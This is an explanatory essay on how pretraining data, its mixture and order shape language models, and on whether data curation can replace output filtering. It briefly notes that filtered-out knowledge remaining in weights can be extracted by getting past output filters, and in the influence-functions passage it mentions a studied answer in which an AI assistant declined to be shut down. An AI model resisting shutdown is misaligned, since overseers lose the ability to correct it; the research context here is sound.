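# How Pretraining Data and Its Order Shape Language Models, and Whether Data Curation Can Replace Output Filtering

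## What is in a pretraining corpus, and where can a developer intervene?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that now usually runs to trillions of words. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions improve. These weights store whatever the model has learned about chemistry or French grammar. A developer can therefore change the model by curating the corpus, which means removing some of the text, rewriting some, showing some of it more often, or changing its order. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and place a separate check, called an output filter, between the model and its users.

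### What goes in

The companies that build the strongest models describe their training data only in outline. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit that a model reads and predicts). The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), pages from OpenAI's own crawler, material from partners, user data from products such as ChatGPT, and text generated by earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, gives the same size range and lists much the same sources, plus "acquired physical texts".

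Developers disclose little beyond that. The research group AIAL (2026), in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, found no developer that named the websites it crawls. Most mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version, so an outsider cannot work out which pages a model was trained on.

Real counts are available only from projects that publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, down to the individual processing steps. The models are a year old and much smaller than the leading commercial models, whose pipelines probably differ in detail, but Olmo 3's order of operations is typical of open projects.

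### The path of one web page

Suppose a web page contains university lecture notes on how influenza spreads among wild ducks. First, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, fetches the page. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl captured 2.10 billion pages in a little over two weeks, and only 479 million of the addresses were new. So if the lecture notes have been online for some years, the archive probably holds many copies of them.

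The next step is text extraction. A saved page is mostly layout code, menus and scripts, and the extractor keeps the readable part. In the June crawl, the compressed raw pages take up 82.68 tebibytes and the plain-text versions take up 5.69 tebibytes.

Developers then filter and deduplicate the documents. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. They used simple rules to remove pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, documents of extreme length, documents full of symbols or internal repetition, and anything not in English. These rules removed 84.6% of the pool and left 38.8 billion documents. They then removed duplicates in three passes. The first deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of what remained. The second looked for near-copies, such as the same article under two different site headers, and kept the most recent. The third cut long passages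 that recurred across the corpus. This left 9.7 billion documents, roughly one in 26 of the originals.

Other projects reach similar proportions using a different method. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that deletes exact copies before most of its other cleaning, and this step alone reduces 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Copies turn up even when a team starts from ready-made datasets, because many of them derive from the same crawls. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, reports that the open project Marin pooled 152 datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and found that 2.33 billion of those documents were redundant. Marin also deletes documents that contain the answers to standard tests, because training on the answers inflates a model's scores.

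These figures depend on how the developer extracts and filters text from the web. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) replaced both the extractor and the filtering rules with a language model that follows a written description of useful training text. This method produced 13.5 times as many training tokens from the same crawl data as DCLM, the older pipeline on which Olmo 3's rules are modelled. Models trained on the result also predicted text better. Much of what older pipelines discard is evidently usable, and a developer's choices about extraction and filtering have important effects even before they consider harmful content.

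If the duck notes survive, two small programs label them, one by topic and one by estimated quality. The labels place them in one of 480 buckets (24 topics with 20 quality bands each). The developer then decides how much to draw from each bucket, usually after testing many candidate mixtures on small models. In Olmo 3, the pages rated highest could appear up to seven times, and those rated lowest were left out. The table compares the data Ettinger and colleagues had available with the data they trained their model on.

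| Source | Tokens available | Share of available text | Tokens in training mix | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 0.4% | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers with LaTeX source | 21.4 billion | 0.2% | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
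| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

Pretraining on this mix used most of the project's computing power. The next stage, mid-training, was much shorter and used 100 billion tokens of selected text. About 19% of that text was synthetic mathematics, meaning exercises and explanations that other models wrote. The rest included quiz questions, worked reasoning and some of the better web pages from the first stage. The duck notes could have appeared again in this stage. After a further stage on long documents, the project had a base model, which continues any text it is given but has had little training as an assistant.

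Post-training supplies that practice. The developer trains the model on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then with rewards for answers that a program can check. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this took about nine days, compared with about 47 for everything before it. When someone later asks the finished assistant why bird flu turns up in duck ponds, the lecture notes are no longer on the machine, and all that remains of them is a very slight adjustment to the weights.

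### What training minimises

The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. If the notes continue with "water", the loss is 0.69 if the model gave "water" a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. After each batch of text, training shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

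A corpus has several sources, and the developer decides how often to sample from each. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) defines the setup in just these terms: a list of positive shares that add up to one, where each share is the probability of drawing the next sample from that source. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) uses the same definition. The quantity that training pushes down is then

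$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, L_k(\theta), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *w<sub>k</sub>* is the share of source *k*, and *L<sub>k</sub>* is the model's average loss on text from that source. The total loss is the sum of each source's share times its average loss.

In a corpus of 90% web text and 10% code, reducing the model's loss on web text by 0.1 lowers the overall loss by 0.09, while the same reduction on code lowers it by 0.01. When the model lacks the capacity to learn both well, training will mostly prioritize web text. Ettinger and colleagues raised code from 1.5% of the available text to 6.9% of the training mix, which gave code between four and five times as much weight in the average update.

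A developer can set the composition, quality and order of the training data. Composition is the list of shares in the formula. Quality concerns the text inside each source. Replacing careless pages with careful ones leaves the shares unchanged, but *L<sub>k</sub>* then measures prediction of different text. The formula doesn't show order, because it describes one stage of training with one set of shares. A developer who imposes an order changes the shares as training proceeds, as happened in Olmo 3's mid-training. Spreading the same mathematics data evenly over the whole run would have given identical totals but quite possibly a different model, partly because developers usually make smaller updates towards the end.

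A fourth setting, often treated as part of the first, is the weight given to each source's loss. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) keeps the sampled text fixed and multiplies the loss on one source, so the model sees no extra mathematics but learns more strongly from what it sees. With a suitable multiplier, scores rose on both a general knowledge test and a school mathematics test, compared with plain mixing. A developer can therefore choose how much of a subject a model sees separately from how strongly that subject affects its weights, even though a larger share ordinarily increases both.

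### Before the weights and after them

All of these settings affect the weights, whereas an output filter is a separate program that leaves them unchanged. It reads the model's answer, and often the request too, and stops the exchange if it finds something the developer has ruled out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between safeguards "baked into the model parameters" and external ones that work during use. Post-training belongs to the first group because it changes the weights, but safety training at that stage mostly teaches a model to decline and leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place.

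Two of Anthropic's models show how much an outer layer can change by itself. According to the document released with them, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5, the version for general access, has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In areas where its safety classifiers don't trigger, Fable 5's scores are broadly comparable to those of Mythos 5. Where they do, Anthropic reports scores similar to those of Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

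If a developer deletes every text on duck influenza before training, the model can't reveal anything about the subject unless it can piece the facts together from elsewhere. If the developer filters the model's answers instead, the model still contains the knowledge, and anyone who gets past the filter or runs the weights without it can extract it.

### Rare documents and false alarms

Curation and output filtering both depend on distinguishing harmful text from harmless text, and at this scale a program has to do it. The program, called a classifier, reads a text and returns a score, such as the estimated probability that the text is harmful. The developer picks a threshold and removes every text that scores above it.

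In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. The filter first checked each document for suspicious terms such as "pathogen", because looking up words takes little compute. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents then assessed the rest. In the mid-training data, the word list flagged 9.36% of documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, which left 4.96% to be removed. For example, the word list would flag lecture notes on duck influenza, but the classifier might clear them.

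The recall of such a filter is the proportion of harmful documents it catches, and its precision is the proportion of flagged documents that are harmful. When harmful documents are rare, a filter with high recall usually has very low precision.

Suppose 1 document in 10,000 is harmful, recall is 95%, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. In a million documents, the filter removes 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The developer loses about 100 harmless documents for each harmful one removed, so precision is below 1%. On a pool the size of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents, the same rates would remove about 97 million harmless documents and leave about 48,500 harmful ones.

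A stricter threshold removes fewer harmless pages but misses more harmful ones, and only a better classifier can reduce both errors. If a stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but lowered recall to 80%, the filter would remove only 1,000 harmless pages from the million documents, but it would miss 20 harmful ones instead of 5.

Losing 1% of a corpus matters little by volume, since the earlier steps discarded 96% of the documents. But a filter's false positives are concentrated in text that resembles its target, so a filter for dangerous virology will remove ordinary virology far more often than text on unrelated subjects.

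The arithmetic is the same for an output filter, with requests in place of documents, but the errors have different consequences. A false alarm in training removes a single page that nobody will miss, while a false alarm in an output filter denies someone an answer to a legitimate question, and there would be 9,999 of those per million requests. One harmful page left among billions may teach a model very little, but a harmful answer that gets past an output filter reaches the user in full. A developer therefore has reason to filter training data more aggressively than answers, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

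### Why the answer depends on the risk

Whether a developer who curated the corpus well enough could do without the output filter probably depends on the risk, because some risks are better handled by curation and others by filtering.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can put filters around it. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without those filters, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. Curation therefore looks indispensable for open models, though its protection may not last. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested curation on protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, which is further training on a small chosen dataset.

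Bengio and colleagues judge that data filtering works better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. A developer can recognise and remove virology texts, but it is much less clear which documents to delete to stop a model from flattering its users. Some harmful information also never passes through the corpus, so only a check at the time of use can catch it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

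Sometimes the developer wants the knowledge to be available to some users. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to vetted partners who defend critical software, and Fable 5, with extra safeguards, to everyone else. A filter can treat the two groups differently because it is separate from the weights. If Anthropic had removed the relevant cybersecurity text before training, both groups would have received the same less knowledgeable model, and Anthropic would have had to train a second one for the defenders.

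## How do patterns in the text become what a model knows and associates?

A model reaches the lowest possible loss by matching how often each word follows a given context in its training text. Take every place in a corpus where the same opening occurs, and let *q* be the fraction of them that continue with "she". If the model gives "she" a probability of *p*, its average loss at those places is

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

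The slope of this curve is −*q*/*p* + (1−*q*)/(1−*p*), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*, and the loss rises on either side. With tens of thousands of possible tokens instead of two, the best probability for each token is still its frequency after that context.

Suppose two sources contain the opening "The nurse put down the chart, and then". The first continues it with "she" 80% of the time and the second 50% of the time. If 70% of the occurrences come from the first source and 30% from the second, the best single prediction for "she" is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, or 71%. The average loss is then 0.602, compared with 0.625 for a model that predicts 80% and 0.693 for one that predicts 50%. If the developer swaps the two shares, the best prediction falls to 59%, which weakens the model's association between nurses and women even though the sentences in each source are unchanged.

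The model predicts 71% only if it can't tell which source it is reading. If the earlier text reveals the source, the model can predict 80% for one source and 50% for the other, which lowers its average loss to 0.558. Training therefore pushes a model to recognise where a text comes from. How often the model writes "she" also depends on how the developer generates text. Sampling from the 71% prediction produces "she" 71% of the time, while always picking the most likely word produces it every time.

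In practice, a model can't keep a tally for each opening, because most openings of more than a few words occur only once. It uses the same weights for similar contexts, so training on a sentence about one nurse changes its predictions about other nurses, and perhaps about midwives.

### Facts that many documents state

When text states a fact, one continuation is far more common than the others. Nearly every document that contains "Dante was born in the city of" continues with "Florence", so the best prediction gives "Florence" a probability close to 100%. Whether the model learns to predict this depends largely on how often the fact appears in its training data.

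Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, the largest model they tested, with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 documents the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question.

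Models do worse on questions with few relevant training documents, but probably not because questions about obscure subjects are harder, since people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on those questions. Kandpal and colleagues also found good evidence that the documents cause the recall. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong anyway.

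Adding more web text may not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that largely the same facts were well covered in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A new corpus built in a similar way will mostly cover the same facts well as the old one.

Later work puts model size and frequency into one formula. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. They checked each reference against bibliographic databases and fitted

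$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The Greek letters α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. Because the two logarithms add up, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. The formula explains 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and between 74% and 94% within a single family. That is a close fit considering that *S* is a stand-in: the researchers counted publications in a catalogue, not documents in the models' training data. They suggest that facts share the same weights and interfere with each other, so that repetition strengthens a fact's signal and extra parameters reduce the interference. Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others.

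A document count also doesn't show which name the documents use. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same person or thing. Pythia-12B, an open research model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Aliases and abbreviations changed answers more often than spelling variants did. Accuracy rose with the frequency of the particular name and with the total frequency of the person or thing under all names, so models seem to carry some, but not all, knowledge from one name to another.

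A name's frequency predicts less about a model's answers when the model has a text to read. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with invented ones and measured how much worse a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model then answered questions about them. If familiarity with the names had been helping, performance should have dropped most on documents with common names. The correlation between name frequency and the drop was −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. This suggests that a name's frequency can't show how much a model relies on memory when the facts are in the text, though it doesn't contradict the findings on recall from memory.

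### Limited room

A model has a fixed number of weights, which limits how many facts it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit with invented biographies, because they then knew exactly how much information the text contained. For instance, a birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits.

Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a birth date takes up roughly eight parameters. This capacity was similar across model sizes and shapes, but it fell to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Varied wording also matters. When each biography always appeared in the same sentences, models could recite it but could rarely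 answer questions about it.

These models were trained only on useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven eighths of the training text junk, consisting of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. More training recovered most of the loss. With 1,000 exposures, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than in the junk-free run with 100. Junk that repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity.

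When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token let the model distinguish the two sources, as in the nurse example, and the model learned during training to prioritize the useful one, though the token itself did not indicate which text was valuable. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get a similar effect by putting the web domain, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each document.

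Real web text competes for a model's capacity more persistently than random junk does. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary educational web pages and varied the biographies' share. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies at any share up to 25%, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given four times as many biographies, stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

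That seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that enough repetition overcomes junk. The likely explanation is that their junk contained almost nothing useful to learn, since most of the people in it appeared less than once on average during training. Ordinary web text always has more patterns to learn, and a small model reduces its total loss more by learning them.

Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A unit of capacity goes wherever it reduces the overall loss most. Spent on a fact, it reduces the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. Spent on web text, it brings a return that shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the easier patterns. Once that return drops below the value of the fact, the fact becomes worth storing, which gives a threshold frequency of

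$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

where *M* is the model's capacity and α (a different constant from the one above) describes how fast the loss on web text falls as models grow. In the experiments the exponent came out at about 1.15, against a predicted 1.28. At 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

The theory also implies that a developer can sometimes teach a model more facts by discarding some of them. If the biographies keep the same share of the training mix, a smaller set means each one appears more often. When Gu and colleagues removed half of the biographies from the 410-million-parameter model's data, accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was still too rare, and accuracy stayed near zero.

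These experiments used small models and unusually uniform facts. Real sources mix easy and hard material, so a model probably won't learn a whole subject all at once, though single facts may still have thresholds. Gu and colleagues found a similar relationship between model size and the popularity of the facts that three families of published models could recall. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) report that larger models don't divide their extra capacity in fixed proportions. When they trained three sizes of model on the same mix of mathematics and general knowledge, going from the medium to the large model improved knowledge much more than mathematics.

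A data filter that misses a few documents on a dangerous subject might still leave too few for a small model to learn the facts, but the same documents could be enough for a larger one. A test on a small model could therefore make a filter look safer than it is.

### Knowing a fact in one direction

An accurate count of the documents that state a fact isn't enough to predict which questions a model can answer about it, because the order in which they state it also matters. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 different wordings but always in the same order. Some sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". For these facts, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name.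 For facts that put the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained order and 0% in reverse, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

A model can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, so the cause isn't an inability to reason. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but the loss does not directly raise the probability of A after B. These are different conditional frequencies, and a left-to-right model learns each from text in the matching order.

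GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues suspect this is because few texts put the parent first, but they couldn't inspect the training data to check.

More text alone doesn't remove the problem, because many facts are rare however large the corpus. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got much better results on reversed questions by training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. The training objective matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different objective from standard left-to-right models, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama, a standard left-to-right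 model, scored 0%. The curse therefore comes from both the text and how a model learns from it, and a developer can weaken it by changing either.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

To find out which documents lie behind an answer, a researcher could remove one, retrain the model and see what changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a document *z* and an answer whose log-probability is *f*, the estimate is

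$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

The last term describes how the loss on the document changes as each weight changes, which determines the direction in which an extra copy of the document would shift the weights. The middle term, the inverse of a matrix called the Hessian, adjusts this shift for how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the weights move in each direction. The first term describes how the answer's probability responds to the resulting shift. A positive score means that counting the document more heavily in training would make the answer more likely.

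The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, which is more than 10<sup>21</sup> entries for a model with 52 billion weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible at that size by treating each layer separately, among other approximations. They found that influence was spread over many texts, so typical answers were not copies of a few sources. The connection between text and answer was also more abstract in larger models. For an answer in which an AI assistant declined to be shut down, the top texts for an 810-million-parameter model merely shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", while those for the 52-billion-parameter model included a scene with a spaceship's computer. A training text's influence dropped to nearly zero when its key phrases came in the opposite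 order to the question and answer, which is separate evidence for the reversal curse, this time from pretraining.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the method to compare factual questions with simple mathematics. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents included the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematics questions, the answer appeared there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, though many of the intermediate results occurred elsewhere in the sample.

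The documents that influenced the model's answers to math questions mostly showed how to solve such problems. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents often included code or a formula for calculating slopes. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas the answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Each document also had less influence on the model's reasoning than on its recall of facts.

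These results depend on how reliable influence functions are. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that they performed poorly in most tests. It attributes this to approximation errors, uncertainty over whether training has converged, and the fact that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. Grosse and colleagues warn that the method captures only small changes around the finished model and may miss larger reorganisations during training. Ruis and colleagues checked the method directly in one experiment, where removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. But they searched only 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data, so the documents that mattered most for reasoning could lie outside the sample. They think this unlikely because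 the documents they found were clearly relevant.

If the distinction holds more widely, facts should be easier to remove than skills. A developer can look for documents that state a particular fact, but the text that teaches a skill may be spread across thousands of documents on other subjects, and a model that has learned the skill may be able to infer some of the missing facts. Even filtering document by document may be too coarse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

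### The lighthouse keeper

Some habits of a finished assistant do not come from its pretraining corpus. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, using plain requests such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one word from a set of 11. More than half contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character named Elias.

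If the models were reproducing the word frequencies of their pretraining text, these words would be common in that text. Hamilton and Mimno checked how often they appear in published novels and in the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models whose data are public. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
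|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels or pretraining text, but still far rarer than in the models' writing. Only 3,053 of 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words. The share of stories that do rises from 3.0% in the example conversations to 8.0% in the preference data (the pairs of better and worse answers) and 10.9% in the data for training with rewards. Hamilton and Mimno therefore suggest that the likely source is small preference datasets combined with powerful training methods. They speculate, but haven't tested, that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and towards a few safe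 alternatives.

The arithmetic at the start of this section helps explain how so few examples could have such a large effect. A model does best by matching the frequencies in its data only while training minimises next-token loss. Training on preferences and rewards favours whichever answers score higher, so it can turn a rare kind of story into the usual one. A developer who wanted fewer lighthouses in a model's stories would probably gain little by removing them from the pretraining corpus.

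## How do developers choose the mixture, and what counts as quality?

The facts and associations a model learns depend on how often each kind of text appears in training, so developers must decide how much to draw from each source. The simplest way is to follow a rule. Proportional sampling gives each source a share proportional to its size, and uniform sampling gives every source the same share. Temperature sampling falls between the two. It raises each source's natural share to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, list eight multilingual models whose developers used temperatures between 1.43 and 3.33. In a corpus of 99% English and 1% Icelandic, a temperature of 1.43 raises Icelandic to about 4% of training, and a temperature of 3.33 raises it to about 20%.

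A rule is easy to apply, but it provides no evidence that one set of shares produces a better model than another. To test this directly, a developer would have to train the full model on every candidate mixture. A single full run takes weeks even for an open model like Olmo 3, so hardly any developer could run more than a few.

### Predicting a large run from many small ones

Developers test mixtures on small models, called proxy models. They divide the corpus into sources or topics, train many proxy models, each on a different mixture, and record each model's loss or test score. They then fit a function that predicts this result from the share of each source or topic in the mixture. Finally, they search for the mixture with the best predicted result and train the large model on it.

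One common choice of function is the exponential mixing law, which Chen and colleagues write in this form (with the symbols changed to match those used earlier):

$$L_i(w) = c_i + a_i \exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_{ij}\, w_j\right)$$

Here *L<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted loss on test text *i*, such as code that the model hasn't seen, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the share of source *j*. The constant *c<sub>i</sub>* is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove, and *a<sub>i</sub>* scales the part that the mixture affects. *t<sub>ij</sub>* describes how source *j* affects the loss on test text *i*. If it is strongly negative, a larger share of that source lowers the loss. The developer estimates *c<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>i</sub>* and *t<sub>ij</sub>* from the small runs.

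In an invented example, a corpus contains only web text and code, with code making up a share *w*. Curves fitted to small runs give a loss of 2.4 + 0.2*e*<sup>1.5*w*</sup> on web text and 0.6 + 1.2*e*<sup>−3*w*</sup> on code. Raising code from zero to 10% cuts the loss on code from 1.80 to 1.49, but going from 30% to 40% only cuts it from 1.09 to 0.96. The loss on web text rises faster and faster as code's share grows. The developer still has to decide how much each loss counts. The share of code that gives the lowest average loss is about 6% if web text counts for 90% of the average and code for 10%, but about 55% if the two count equally.

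### DoReMi and RegMix

DoReMi, an early method, adjusts each source's share of the mixture while a small model trains. The developer first trains a small reference model, then starts training a second one. At each step, an algorithm subtracts the reference model's loss on each source from the second model's loss on the same source. Sources with a larger difference, called the excess loss, get a larger share in the next step. For instance, if the second model has a loss of 3.0 on forum posts and 1.5 on code, and the reference model has 2.9 and 1.1, code gets the bigger increase, although forum posts are harder to predict. The developer then averages the shares over the run and uses the averages for the large model. The aim is to avoid doing badly on any source, so DoReMi doesn't need a benchmark (a standard test).

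*RegMix* (2024) describes a method that trains 512 models with only 1 million parameters each, keeping the mixture fixed within each run, and then fits a regression to predict the result from the shares of all the sources. The method matched DoReMi with about 10% of the computing power. It usually uses decision trees instead of a formula like the exponential law, because the sources interact. The loss on one mathematics dataset fell in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales as that dataset's share rose, but for most sources, including ordinary web pages, a source's own share was a poor guide to the loss on it.

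A developer who changes the goal can reuse RegMix's small runs by measuring a different score and fitting a new regression. DoReMi's goal is built into its training run, so changing it requires a new run. Both methods assume that the best mixtures for a small model are also best for a large one.

Neither method clearly beats a simple rule. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, found that no existing method consistently outperformed simple stratified sampling, a fixed rule that involves no learning. Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, compared nine methods and got better results from rules based on token counts than from manual or learned mixtures. Later papers often report gains over other learned methods, but those gains don't show whether the new methods would beat a simple rule.

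### Marin's 200 buckets

The open project Marin nevertheless learned the mixture for its most recent large training run, using a pipeline called Datakit that Held describes. The project's 152 datasets contained 25.25 trillion tokens. Datakit removed duplicates and any document that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, which left about 23.1 trillion tokens.

Datakit next sorts the documents into 200 buckets by grouping them into 40 topics based on similar content and dividing each topic into five bands by quality score. The boundaries between bands differ for code, prose and mathematics, so code is compared with other code instead of with essays. The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these buckets and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from each bucket's share of the mixture. They kept the low-quality bands in the regression because,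 as Held argues, much of the text a model receives in use is messy.

With 200 shares to estimate, 1,000 runs provide only about five per share. Whether that is enough depends on how the test mixtures differ from one another. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) studied a similar problem, with 288 combinations of topic and format and 1,024 small models. When they followed the usual approach of drawing random mixtures around the corpus's natural proportions, the mixtures were so alike that the scores hardly varied. No regression ranked unseen mixtures well, and the correlation between predicted and actual results never exceeded 0.39.

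Baniecki and colleagues instead filled randomly chosen groups to the maximum allowed share and left the others out. A linear formula then predicted results about as well as more complicated ones. At this level of detail, their chosen mixtures raised benchmark accuracy by 11% on average over the best nonlinear alternative. With only 24 topics, however, the advantage was small or absent. In a larger test with a 4-billion-parameter model, the method gave relative gains of 46% on a programming benchmark and 14% on school mathematics over the usual sampling. That model was trained on only 80 billion tokens, so its baseline scores were probably low, which makes relative gains look large.

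### When small models mislead

The best mixture can change with the size of the model, because a larger model has room for rarer material. Li and colleagues therefore put model size into the formula:

$$L(w, M) = C + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{K_i}{\eta_i(w)^{\alpha_i}\, M^{\beta_i}}$$

In this version, *M* is the size of the model and *η<sub>i</sub>* is the effective share of content type *i*, such as factual recall, summed over all the sources that contain it. The other letters are fitted constants. Because *β<sub>i</sub>* differs between types, some terms shrink faster than others as the model grows, and the developer should shift the shares towards the types where the model still has most to gain. If *β<sub>i</sub>* were the same for every type, all the terms would shrink in proportion and the best mixture would not change.

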